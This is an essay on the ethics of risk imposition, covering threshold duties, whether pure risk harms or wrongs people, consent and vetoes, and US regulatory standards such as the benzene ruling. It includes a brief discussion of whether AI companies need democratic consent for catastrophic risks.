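# The duty not to impose grave risks on others as a ground for limiting dangerous technologies

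## What the duty says and why it needs a threshold

Almost every moral code forbids people to kill or maim one another. The duty not to impose grave risks extends this prohibition from causing harm to risking it. Nobody may expose another person to too high a chance of death, or of serious and lasting injury that money cannot fully compensate. The duty matters for technology because dangerous installations usually endanger people other than their operators, such as those who live near a chemical works or below a dam. These third parties neither made the technology nor chose to use it. If the operators owe each of them a minimum level of safety, an installation can be impermissible even if it does more good than harm overall. That judgment does not require deciding whether the operators deserve blame.

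The difficulty is deciding which risks are "too high". Nearly everything people do puts someone else at some risk, so a duty against all risk would forbid ordinary life. The duty therefore needs a threshold that separates the risks it forbids from those it permits.

### Duties, claims and infringements

A negative duty is a duty to refrain from doing something to others, and a positive duty is a duty to help them. A firm that pipes solvent into a river breaks a negative duty to the people who drink from it, while a firm that fails to filter out somebody else's solvent, when it could do so cheaply, breaks at most a positive one. The duty not to impose grave risks is negative, so it requires a plant's operator not to endanger the neighbours but leaves open whether he must also protect them from floods.

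If the operator owes this duty to the neighbours themselves, and not just to the world at large, then each of them has a claim right against him. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, holds that a claim consists in a constraint on someone else's behaviour. If a woman has a claim that the man next door not burn her, then, other things being equal, he ought not to burn her. If he has a strong reason to go ahead, he ought to ask her for a release first, when there is time, and he may have to compensate her afterwards. She can give up the claim by consenting.

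Claims can be overridden, and Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) explains how by distinguishing infringing a right from violating it. Someone infringes a right by doing what its holder has a right that they not do, and a violation is an infringement that is also wrong. In Thomson's example, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply is in a locked box on the porch of an owner who is out of town. Passers-by who break the box open to save the child infringe the owner's rights but do not violate them, because saving the child was not wrong. Thomson argues that the owner still had those rights during the emergency, because the rescuers must afterwards offer to pay at least part of the cost, which would be odd if she had never had a right against them. The child's need would not have been enough to justify killing the owner. A right is absolute when every infringement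 of it is a violation, and Thomson thinks it plain that property rights, at least, are not absolute.

Decision theorists speak of "risk" when the chooser knows the probabilities and "uncertainty" when she does not. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that, strictly speaking, the probabilities are known only for textbook devices such as fair dice and coins, and that people who speak of known probabilities elsewhere have simplified. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, therefore uses "risk" for any realistic possibility of harm, whether or not anyone can quantify it. This usage suits a moral duty better, because the neighbours of a new kind of reactor have no less at stake when its engineers cannot calculate the failure rate.

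### The paralysis problem

A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, and the chamber is empty. The stranger is neither hurt nor frightened. Yet Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that the stranger would regard the act as a violation of his rights, that a bystander could have used force to prevent it, and that the state could punish it. The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be harmed and also a right not to be put at risk. Thomson calls the claim that we have this second right the Risk Thesis. Philosophers disagree about why a risk that causes no harm should wrong anyone.

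Without a threshold, the Risk Thesis would forbid even using a toaster. In Smith's example, there is some chance, perhaps one in billions, that using one will start a fire that kills a neighbour. Driving and cooking with gas carry larger risks, as does nearly any technology that involves speed, heat, pressure or poison. If other people had an absolute right against all these risks, almost nothing would be permitted. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and Holm, in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), describes it as an influential criticism of the idea that people have a right against risk.

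In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked "how slight a probability" of a rights-violating harm is itself a violation. He considered multiplying the probability of the harm by its size and counting the act as a violation when the product reaches a fixed value. That value could be the size of the smallest harm that violates a right when it is certain to happen. Under the natural-rights tradition, however, there is no such minimum, because stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Nozick could not see how to draw a principled line within that tradition. He allowed in a footnote that some theory might fix one by considerations other than probability, but he thought nobody had yet produced such a theory.

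The objection based on stealing a penny or a pin is weaker against a duty that covers only grave harm. Such a duty already sets a minimum severity, so adding a minimum probability is consistent with it. The objection that any particular number is arbitrary remains serious.

If no threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable risks, Nozick saw three possible policies for a risky act: ban it, allow it if the agent compensates those he actually harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. The second policy fails when the victim dies, because he cannot be compensated. The third is fairer but would be enormously expensive to administer. Nozick also discussed the legal philosopher Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death in return for the freedom to pursue their own ends. This is an attractive account of why driving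 is permissible, but Nozick worried that children may die from other people's risks before they have imposed any of their own.

Thomson imagined a man who, while clearing his land, throws a log into the highway. A neighbour who walks that way every morning sees it in time and steps over it. If the man infringed the neighbour's claim by endangering him, he presumably also infringed the claim of someone in Hong Kong, who might have changed his plans, flown in and tripped. Thomson would rather avoid a theory on which everyone who could have reached the spot has a claim. She considered limiting the right to high risks, and asked "how high is high?" It was also unclear what to measure, since the neighbour might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck, and none of these is *the* harm that he risked. Confining the duty to grave harm removes part of that difficulty, because one adds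 up the chances of the grave outcomes and ignores the bruise.

She concluded that Russian roulette is wrong because it imposes a high risk without justification, and that we can explain this without a claim right. This view keeps a duty not to impose high risks but drops the idea that the duty corresponds to a right held by the person put at risk. It therefore also loses the simplest account of why that person's consent should make a difference.

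Hansson treats the difficulty as one case of a general problem in moral theory, which he calls the causal dilution problem. Moral theories deal with acts whose outcomes are settled, and it is unclear what any of them implies about acts that might turn out badly. Extending every prohibition on harm to every chance of harm would make society impossible. A probability limit would have to come from outside the theory of rights, and a requirement of actual consent would let anyone veto a neighbour's car or coal fire. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Hansson proposes a provisional right against all exposure to risk, which is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

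In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) accepts the Risk Thesis without restriction. He holds that every imposition of risk infringes a right, but that most of these infringements are permissible because rights are not absolute. He discounts the harm by its probability to find the burden on the person at risk, and the heavier the burden, the more good the act must do. A drive in the country needs very little good to justify it, while speeding needs something like a critically injured passenger. Smith objects that a right means little if a wish for toast can justify infringing it, which seems a fair objection where the risks are small. But McCarthy also holds that some risks, such as exposing a person to high levels of radiation, are so great that no amount of good would justify them in normal circumstances, which in effect sets a threshold. Holm finds practical problems with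 both the threshold and the retreat from absolute rights, and concludes that the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk unless somebody supplies an adequate account of the threshold.

### The schema and its four variables

The threshold duty, then, has this form:

> An agent must not do X if X gives another person a chance of grave harm above t, unless a listed justification applies.

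So far the duty is only a schema. Suppose a plant exposes each of its 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death every year. The expected number of deaths is 10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. Whether the operator breaks the duty depends on how one fills in the schema's four variables.

Each neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by the plant in a given year. If the deaths are independent of one another, the chance that the plant kills at least one of the 10,000 neighbours that year is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5%. The schema as written applies to each person separately, so the smaller figure is compared with t. It also matters who is counted, because a worker who took a job at the plant knowing the danger, and for higher pay, has a different complaint from a child who lives across the road.

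The most workable reading of the duty is evidence-relative, meaning that it uses the chance of harm supported by the evidence available at the time. Placani and Broadhead, in *Risk and Responsibility in Context* (2024), distinguish objective probabilities, typically the frequency of an event in some class of cases, from subjective ones, which are degrees of belief. A frequency depends on the class chosen, so the figure for all the neighbours may be far too low for those with weak lungs. Degrees of belief vary from person to person, and an operator should not be able to satisfy the duty by being optimistic. Judging an act only by its outcome also fails. Hansson imagines an engineer who sends a very heavy load over an unreinforced bridge with a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds. If only outcomes counted, she acted rightly, which few would accept, and the outcome could not have guided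 her beforehand.

Smith doubts that probability alone can measure risk. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a revolver picked at random from an enormous number of revolvers, only one of which is loaded, may impose a smaller chance of death than a toaster does, yet the act still seems outrageous. His explanation is that a death by roulette would be a normal result of the act and need no special explanation, whereas a death by toaster would require something like faulty wiring. He proposes this as a second sense of "risk" alongside the probabilistic one.

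The threshold t must specify a period of time as well as a probability. If a plant gives a neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year, the chance over fifty years is about 1 in 2,000. Hansson reports that the most commonly proposed limits of concern for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, so the choice between a yearly and a lifetime limit could determine whether the plant's risk exceeds the threshold.

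The duty needs a list of exceptions. Consent is the least controversial. Self-defence and some emergencies are also good candidates, and so perhaps are shared practices like driving, which also benefit the people they put at risk. The list cannot include a general exception for acts whose total benefits exceed their total risks, because the duty would then become a cost-benefit test. Nozick's cases suggest asking instead whether the activity is an important part of nearly everyone's life. If an epileptic is banned from driving, Nozick thinks those who gain safety from the ban should compensate her, since almost everyone drives and she is badly placed without a car. But if residents stop a factory from using an efficient but very dangerous process, they owe the manufacturer nothing for his lost profit. A new technology will usually resemble the factory process at first. Nozick admitted, however,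 that this approach depends heavily on how actions are classified, and a technology's classification may change if it becomes as important to most people as driving.

### Two neighbouring principles

Someone who maximises expected welfare would multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability, add up the results across everybody, and choose the act with the highest total. She would weigh the plant's 0.1 expected deaths a year against its output, without asking whether the neighbours share in the proceeds. Counting only deaths, she would also be indifferent between this plant and one that gave a single neighbour a 1 in 10 chance of death every year. With t at 1 in 10,000 a year, the duty permits the first plant and forbids the second. Hansson describes a case in which such concern for individuals increases expected deaths. A factory has a gas leak. The manager can send in the one competent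 repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 people outside a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Venting means ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, yet the duty favours it for any t between those two chances, unless the repairman volunteers or the list has an exception for emergencies. Hansson thinks a rational person could choose to vent. Many people would not, and a defender of the duty has to address that objection. Maximising expected welfare has its own weakness when dangers are rare and enormous. A policy of minimising expected deaths reliably saves lives over thousands of road accidents because chance evens out, but Hansson notes that this does not happen with a nuclear war.

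The precautionary principle concerns evidence. In its usual form, it permits or requires governments to act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it is real. Hansson gives the example of a chemical that researchers have grounds to suspect is harmful but have not shown to be. Ignoring every warning short of full scientific proof would be neither rational nor morally defensible, Hansson argues, so policy may need a lower standard of proof than a textbook does. Anyone who applies the threshold duty to a new technology must also choose a standard of proof when estimating the probability of harm. But the precautionary principle also covers threats that no person imposes on another, such as a natural toxin in food, and it adds nothing once the evidence is complete. Even if toxicologists had measured the plant's risk at exactly 1 in 100,000, the neighbours could still object that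 it was too high.

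## How a risk can wrong someone who is never harmed

In about nine years out of ten, the plant with 10,000 neighbours kills none of them. Its operator still exposes each of them to a risk of death, and if that risk exceeds the threshold, he breaches his duty to all 10,000. But what complaint does a neighbour have if the plant didn't harm her health that year and she never thought about it?

Some neighbours lie awake worrying or pay to move house, so the plant has made them worse off. Steigleder sees two difficulties in basing the duty on such reactions: we would have to decide which fears are reasonable, and people who don't know about the danger would have no complaint. The hard cases are therefore "pure" risks, where the harm never happens and the risk causes no fear or disruption.

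Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, explains why it would be convenient if pure risks were themselves harmful. Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Many theories of rights tie the strength of a right to the harm its holder would suffer if others violated it, which is why a right against torture is stronger than a right against a slap. Most accounts of self-defence permit only force proportionate to the harm it averts. Someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping housemate, and finds the chamber empty, has apparently done no harm. On these views, it is therefore hard to justify restricting her liberty, to explain how she violated a strong right, or to justify using force against her. These problems would disappear if putting the housemate at risk were itself a harm.

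### Risk as a harm

Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, holds that being put at risk is itself a harm. She distinguishes "outcome-harm", the injury itself, from "risk-harm", which a person suffers by being in danger, even if the injury never comes. In an example Steigleder adapts from her, an airline lets a full plane take off with defects that could, in bad conditions, stop an engine and bring the plane down. Each passenger's chance of dying has gone up, and it is natural to think that the passengers are already worse off, even if they land safely.

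Bowen traces her view to a theory of well-being on which people's lives go worse when their desires go unmet. People want not to be in danger, and the airline frustrates that desire whether or not the plane crashes. He dismisses the objection that a thrill-seeker might welcome the danger, because anyone who measures well-being by desires already accepts that it varies with them. Another objection is that only fully informed desires count, and a fully informed passenger would know whether the plane was going to crash, so no risk would remain. Bowen replies that a person can know everything about her circumstances without knowing the outcome. A man whose cherry allergy flares up half the time can learn all about it from his doctor and still be taking a chance when he eats cherry pie.

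Bowen's own objection is harder to meet. Suppose a skier hopes for snow in the mountains, and it snows, but he never gets there. The snow does him no good, because he wanted it only for skiing. Similarly, people want to be out of danger because they don't want to get hurt, and someone who comes through unhurt has got what they wanted safety for. A few people may dislike risk for its own sake. If so, the roulette player harms only the housemates who have this unusual preference, although she plainly wrongs any housemate she puts at risk.

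The arithmetic is also a problem. Suppose one victim has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another a 25% chance of the same shock, and both receive it. If the shock is a harm of 100 and risk-harm is proportional to probability, their total harms are 150 and 125. Yet nobody would think the first victim was harmed more. Finkelstein replies that the outcome-harm absorbs the risk-harm, which makes both totals 100. But Bowen points out that the shock itself has then made the first victim worse off by only 50 and the second by 75, although the shocks were identical.

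This last objection is serious for anyone who wants to add risk-harms to other harms, as a court awarding damages would have to. Zhou still defends the view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, arguing that people can suffer harm from risks they do not want, while conceding that this account is widely unpopular.

### A toxin that sickens one worker in four

The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, rejects risk-harm because of what probabilities are. Steigleder reconstructs the argument with an example close to one of Perry's. Experience shows that about 25% of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work develop a severe respiratory disease. If a factory exposes 400 men to that dose, we can expect about 100 of them to fall ill. On Perry's argument, this does not mean that each of the 400 has a 25% risk as a physical condition of his own.

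On the simplest version of the biology, however, the toxin acts only on men with a certain characteristic, which 100 of the 400 exposed men have. The exposure makes those 100 ill and does not affect the other 300. The 25% figure describes the group, and applying it to one man reflects our ignorance of whether he has the characteristic. If a blood test for it became available, his risk would change to 100% or zero, though nothing in his body had changed. Sorting the men by age or smoking habits would produce different figures. The argument depends on the outcome already being settled at the scale of lungs and toxins. Perry is inclined to think that it is, whatever may be true of subatomic particles.

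He later accepted, following the philosopher Peter Railton, that this is too simple for some toxins. The dose may leave a hidden change in every man, so that an infection he would once have easily recovered from now makes him gravely ill. Each of the 400 is then in a worse condition than before, and Steigleder thinks it makes sense to call that a harm. So whether a risk is also a harm can depend on the mechanism, which is often unknown for a new technology. That is a good reason not to make the duty depend on whether the risk is a harm.

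In Perry's view, the 300 unaffected men may still have a complaint. He distinguishes a person's core interests, such as life, health and an intact body, from secondary interests that exist for the sake of the core ones. For example, a person's interest in not being injured gives him a secondary interest in other people not trying to injure him and not taking chances with his safety. Perry counts only setbacks to core interests as harms, but he thinks a secondary interest can still give rise to a right. He relies on Joseph Raz's theory that a person has a right when one of his interests is reason enough to hold someone else to a duty.

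Some familiar rights can be violated without causing harm. Suppose a woman promises a man that she will turn a pirouette at a certain hour, and then doesn't bother. He never relied on the promise and never finds out that she broke it, so he suffers no harm. But he had a right to the pirouette, and she violated it. Similarly, a trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no trace violates the owner's right without harming the owner.

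Steigleder and the legal philosopher John Oberdiek question this account because they doubt that an interest with only instrumental value is weighty enough to bind other people. The toxin case raises a worse difficulty. The secondary interest matters because of the core interest it protects, but on the simple biology the exposure never threatened the health of the 300. It is therefore unclear why a right that exists for the sake of their health should forbid something that could not affect it. Perry could answer that nobody can pick out the 100 vulnerable men, so only a rule covering all 400 will protect them. That is an excellent reason to have the rule, but it does less to explain why breaking it wrongs a man who was immune all along.

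### Fewer safe options

Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, agrees that pure risk does no material harm but argues that it can wrong people by reducing their autonomy. He follows Raz in holding that an autonomous person has a range of worthwhile options. Someone who lays traps near a path reduces that range. A walker who happens to miss every trap is unhurt, but she can no longer safely step everywhere she could before, whether or not she knows about the traps. In another of his examples, every red car of a certain model explodes in use and no blue one does. A buyer who chooses blue has lost the option of a safe red car without noticing.

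The account fits some technological risks well. A firm that contaminates a river takes away the option of swimming in it, even in a summer when nobody goes in. In other cases the account is strained. A reviewer for Jotwell (2013), an online journal of legal scholarship, complained that to speak of risk as limiting options is "to speak metaphorically twice over". Steigleder asks which option an immune worker loses when he breathes the toxin, and it is difficult to name one. He adds that people often have no grievance when they lose options. Workmen who dig up a pavement to lay pipes also make certain steps unsafe, but if they fence the holes and leave a way round, they violate nobody's rights. People object to a hidden trap because it might injure them, so the objection rests on their interest in not being injured. Oberdiek concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from someone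 who lives in a city, so his account does not cover every risk.

Bowen's counterexamples are the most damaging to the view that a risk wrongs people by taking away their autonomous choices. A baby has no such choices to lose, and neither does a person in the last stages of Alzheimer's disease, yet it would be monstrous to play Russian roulette on either of them. The view also has trouble with the sleeping housemate, who would have lost every option if the gun had gone off, but who wakes to the same choices as before because it did not. A duty that limits dangerous technologies should protect infants, since they also live near chemical works.

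Placani argues instead that some deliberately imposed risks harm people by setting back their interest in dignity. Bowen objects that putting someone at risk is disrespectful because there is already a duty to that person not to do it, so the appeal to dignity doesn't explain where the duty comes from.

### Endangerment as an infringement

McCarthy holds that every imposition of risk infringes a right, a position that does not require risk to be a harm. The immune worker has a complaint simply because the factory put him at risk, and the only remaining question is whether the factory had a good enough reason. This avoids the difficulties about desires and options, but it leaves open why people have such a right.

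Steigleder argues for a more limited right in three steps. The first returns to the toxin example, where nobody knows what makes a man susceptible. The employer cannot rule out any of the 400, so he has to assume that he is endangering each of them. Each man also has a right to his health, so the employer has a duty not to damage it. By exposing the man, the employer makes himself more likely to violate that duty. The right not to be harmed therefore limits his freedom to expose people.

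Endangering people differs from harming them because nobody can entirely avoid putting others at risk. A complete ban on doing so would severely restrict the freedom of those who had to obey it, and they have rights too. So exposing others to danger can be justified if the reasons are strong enough.

The last step deals with dangers that turn out never to have existed. Two men walk into a room where a pistol lies on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. On a whim, one of them picks it up, aims at the other and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so his companion was never in any danger. Pulling the trigger was still wrong, and it would have been wrong even if the companion had been looking the other way. Steigleder concludes that we should judge an action by what a reasonable person would have to assume beforehand, because nobody can act on knowledge that comes later. The immune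 worker therefore has the same claim as the susceptible one, since nobody could tell them apart when the employer made his decision.

Steigleder derives two principles from this. Every person has a right not to be exposed to relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and every person has, within limits, a right to do things that put others at risk. He divides risks into two classes according to which principle governs them. He disagrees with McCarthy about the right to put others at risk. In Steigleder's view, a careful driver has a right to drive, so she does not infringe the pedestrian's right and needs no excuse. Serious risks that nobody controls remain prohibited by default, because the parties have unequal power. The agent can decide whether to act, while the people he endangers can only wait to see what happens.

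He expects readers to call these "pseudo-principles", because so much depends on what "sufficient reasons" and "within limits" mean, and replies that the underlying theory of rights fills in the gaps. This is only partly reassuring, since most of the disputes are about how to fill them in. A stronger objection is that everyone can agree that the man with the pistol acted wrongly without agreeing that he wronged his companion. Thomson thought that the wrong in Russian roulette could be explained without a claim right. The best reply is probably that the man owes it to his companion not to shoot him, and must therefore also owe him the precautions needed to keep that duty. If that is right, the explanation covers babies, sleepers and immune workers alike, which none of the accounts based on harm or autonomy does.

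### Stopping an act or paying for it

Private law mostly imposes liability only after an injury. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, note that courts and scholars often describe harm as a general requirement of tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, considers what he calls frequentist risk, meaning how often people in a given class are harmed. He argues that if tort and criminal liability presuppose harm, imposing this kind of risk should lead to neither. He also argues that American regulators should stop focusing on it, a focus that the Supreme Court encouraged in a 1980 case about benzene.

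If Finkelstein is right, exposure to a risk is itself a harm, and the law could award damages for it or forbid it. But if that harm shrinks with the probability of illness, somebody can usually afford to pay for it. If the respiratory disease costs each victim $100,000, paying each of the 400 workers for a 25% risk would cost 400 × $25,000, or $10 million. The employer would owe the same amount if he waited and paid 100 sick workers in full. An employer who makes $11 million from the process would pay and keep using it.

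McCarthy's theory also tends to require compensation. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta report his suggestion that existing compensation practices reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose, and defend it against the charge that it conflicts with negligence law. For all but the gravest risks, McCarthy permits the act if it does enough good.

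The rights that Perry and Steigleder defend apply at the moment of decision. Even if all goes well and there may be nothing to compensate, the agent should not have gone ahead. Reeves (2015), in *Standard Threats*, sees the same advantage in human rights. He takes them to protect people largely against the imposition of risk, not against harm as such, so they can guide policy before anything has gone wrong. Steigleder's right is stronger here than Perry's because it requires the agent to give sufficient reasons before acting. Perry's right rests on an instrumental interest, so an agent can reply that the protection achieves too little on this occasion to be worth having. Oberdiek's account can also rule out an act beforehand, but only on behalf of people who have options to lose. A risk to the whole of humanity calls for a duty that applies beforehand, because afterwards there would be nobody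 left to compensate.

### Consent as a waiver

A person who has a right against some risk can waive that right. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, collects the features that writers on the ethics of risk treat as important, including whether the harm would be great, whether the person at risk consents, whether he is also the one who might benefit, and who makes the decision. Knutsson imagines an old hermit without family or friends who swims for pleasure although he may drown. Hardly anyone would object. It is much worse to risk another person's life to make a fortune for oneself. People who live near a dangerous installation are usually closer to the second case, since others make the decision and take most of the profit.

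Informed consent in medicine is the most developed practice of waiving such rights. Before an operation, the surgeon must tell the patient what she proposes to do, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are. The patient must understand this and decide without coercion, and he may refuse for a bad reason or for no reason. If the surgeon operates on a competent patient against his will, she wrongs him even if the operation is a complete success.

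Free choice is hard to define. Steigleder compares a patient who will soon die without a very dangerous operation with a worker who must breathe dangerous chemicals or leave his family without support. It may be rational for both to accept. The patient's acceptance normally entitles the surgeon to operate, but the worker's does not entitle the employer to expose him, at least if she could easily make the work safer. The surgeon did not create the patient's predicament. The employer may not have caused the worker's poverty either, but she controls the working conditions and is exploiting his need. If she has taken every possible precaution, and the worker accepts the remaining danger for extra pay, his consent can count, although she must still ensure that he and his family have support if he falls ill. By the same reasoning, families who live beside a chemical works because they cannot afford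 to leave have not consented to its risks by staying.

### The veto problem

A patient can refuse an operation without preventing anyone else from having one. A dam or a power station endangers thousands of people at once, and it cannot endanger only those who agree, so requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. If a power station has 10,000 neighbours and each is 99.9% likely to consent, independently of the others, the chance that they all consent is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. In practice it would be lower still, because anyone who noticed that the project depended on her consent could hold out for a very large sum.

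The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, accepts that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit projects that affect many people, and would halt the technological progress behind much of today's wealth. An obvious compromise is to require less than unanimity, such as a large majority or the agreement of elected representatives. Hansson refuses to call this informed consent because, as he puts it in a 2006 discussion that Häggström quotes, it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

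A person's consent removes a complaint because the complaint would have been theirs. If 95% of the neighbours vote for the plant, the other 5% are still unwilling and just as exposed to its risks. The majority cannot waive the minority's rights, any more than one patient can consent to another's surgery. Building the plant over the minority's objections therefore needs some justification other than consent.

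### Hypothetical and democratic consent

One candidate is the consent that people would give if asked and thinking clearly. Doctors rely on something like this when they treat an unconscious patient after an accident, but their excuse for not asking ends when the patient wakes up. When people can answer, the claim that they would have agreed is a weak justification. A woman might well have sold her car at a fair price, but that does not entitle anybody to leave the money on her doorstep and take the car.

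Hypothetical consent is more persuasive as a test of whether a risk is fair to each person who bears it. The reasons they would have for agreeing then justify the risk, and the imagined agreement adds little. Steigleder seems to see it this way. He accepts only direct and explicit consent as a waiver, and gives a separate justification for practices that permanently expose people to serious risk. Such a practice may be acceptable if it is needed to prevent greater risks, if everyone it affects ends up with their rights better protected overall, and if society supports the people it harms. He rules out exposing one group merely to make another safer.

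Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the earth's climate, raises these questions on a global scale. One proposal is to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Nobody could opt out of the effects, so the familiar form of informed consent is unavailable. Häggström cites a 2016 discussion by Wong of whether the concept can be extended to such cases. A single veto would block the scheme and leave everyone else exposed to the warming it was meant to limit, so a refusal here is not as harmless to others as a patient's refusal of surgery. If the particles reduced the danger for everybody, a good case could be made for the scheme on Steigleder's terms. But if they cooled most countries and disrupted the rains in one, the farmers there would bear a new risk for other people's safety, and the claim that they would have agreed to it would not justify imposing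 it on them.

Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhumanly capable AI, because both could have enormous effects on virtually everyone. In August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5, he compared the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap in a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and the passengers say no. Häggström observes that Altman, unlike the driver, had asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

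Häggström argues that AI companies need democratically legitimate collective consent before they proceed with their plans. He does not demand individual consent, since that would give each of the world's eight billion people a veto. Even if the plans succeed without catastrophe, he expects them to wreak havoc in every sector of the labour market and transform society. Imposing this on people without clear democratic consent seems unjust to him. Genuine consent would require election campaigns centred on the risks of AI and voters who were well informed about them, and he wrote that the world had neither in 2025.

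The demand for democratic approval is reasonable, but it changes the kind of argument he is making. He begins by saying that it seems immoral for Altman to risk his life without his informed consent, which is a complaint each person has on his own behalf. A vote cannot waive that complaint for the losing side. But it can give the decision a kind of legitimacy that no company has by itself, by letting the people at risk hear the arguments, choose who decides and remove them later. Democratic approval is therefore a possible justification for imposing a grave risk, though a limited one, since a majority may not vote to make a minority play Russian roulette.

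It also matters who votes. A model built in California could endanger people in Nairobi and Jakarta, who have no say in American elections, and young children, who cannot vote anywhere. Häggström asks for the consent of "the population at large", but no existing electorate is large enough to consent to a risk to all of humanity.

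## Where the threshold should lie

A vote can settle who decides about a risk, but the decider still has to know how much risk is too much. The threshold duty doesn't specify this, since the threshold t could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Regulators have had to set limits for particular chemicals and power stations, and the arguments over those limits show what a threshold is needed for.

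### Three standards of precaution

In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* (2018), the legal scholar Gregory Keating finds three standards in American law for how far people must reduce the risks they create. Under the safe-level standard, they must reduce risk until no significant risk of devastating injury remains, whatever the cost. The feasibility standard lets them stop earlier if going further would threaten the activity's long-run survival. The cost-benefit standard lets them stop once another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm.

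The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies the safe-level standard to pesticide residues on food. A residue is "safe" if there is a reasonable certainty that no harm will result from a person's total exposure to the chemical, from all foods and every other source. Regulators must add an extra margin of safety for infants and children, and they need not consider the cost of reducing residues. Keating's example of the feasibility standard is the Clean Air Act's rule on hazardous air pollutants, which requires the greatest reduction in emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency judges achievable, taking cost into account.

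The safe-level standard normally tolerates the least risk and the cost-benefit standard the most. Keating mentions a possible exception in a footnote. If climbing cliffs without a rope is not worth the danger, as some people think, a cost-benefit test would rule it out, but the feasibility standard would allow it because nobody can make the sport safe without destroying it. The exception matters more for technologies that endanger third parties. A cost-benefit test would rule out a technology that does more harm than good even after every feasible precaution, but the feasibility standard would allow it.

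### The benzene ruling

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is an ingredient of motor fuel and many solvents, and it causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million, but its policy was to presume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and to set the lowest feasible limit.

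The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit. Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, held that OSHA first had to find a "significant" risk at the existing limit. "Safe" does not mean "risk-free", he wrote, and few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant. But a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene if it carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. These figures differ by a factor of a million, so most real disputes could fall between them. Only two of the other eight justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the figures, and Stevens denied that the requirement was a "mathematical straitjacket".

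Benzene itself was one of these disputes. Industry testimony estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, though OSHA refused to rely on that estimate. This is an annual risk of 2 ÷ (6 × 30,000), or 1 in 90,000 per worker, which adds up to 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career. If Stevens had a working life in mind, the industry's own upper estimate was within a factor of two of a risk that he thought a reasonable person might call significant.

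OSHA also expected the new limit to require $266 million of equipment, about $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that, while reducing benzene exposure for only about 35,000 workers. The initial cost was $1,390 per worker in rubber manufacturing, where most of them were employed, but $82,000 per worker in the refineries that produced benzene. On the industry's estimate of deaths, the recurring costs alone came to at least $100 million for each death prevented. Stevens left open whether a limit's benefits must bear a reasonable relation to its costs, so the ruling requires the risk to be significant but does not require a cost-benefit test.

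### The plant under each standard

Suppose that every plant in an industry is like the one with 10,000 neighbours, each of whom faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it each year. Each plant makes a profit of $5 million a year. The regulator values a prevented death at $5 million, a figure Keating uses for illustration, and treats any yearly risk above 1 in a million as significant. The operator could add three precautions, in this order:

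| Precaution | Yearly cost | Each neighbour's yearly risk afterwards | Deaths prevented per year | Value of deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better valves | $200,000 | 5 in a million | 0.05 | $250,000 |
| Double-walled tanks | $3 million | 2 in a million | 0.03 | $150,000 |
| A less toxic process | $4 million | 0.5 in a million | 0.015 | $75,000 |

The cost-benefit standard requires only the valves and leaves an average of one death every 20 years. The feasibility standard also requires the tanks, because the plant can pay for both and still make $1.8 million a year. Using both leaves one death every 50 years. The safe-level standard requires the new process as well. All three precautions together cost $7.2 million, so the plants would close.

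A threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, which the plant already meets, rules out only the worst risks. A standard of precaution then governs how far people must reduce the rest. With a threshold of 1 in a million a year, the duty would amount to the safe-level standard.

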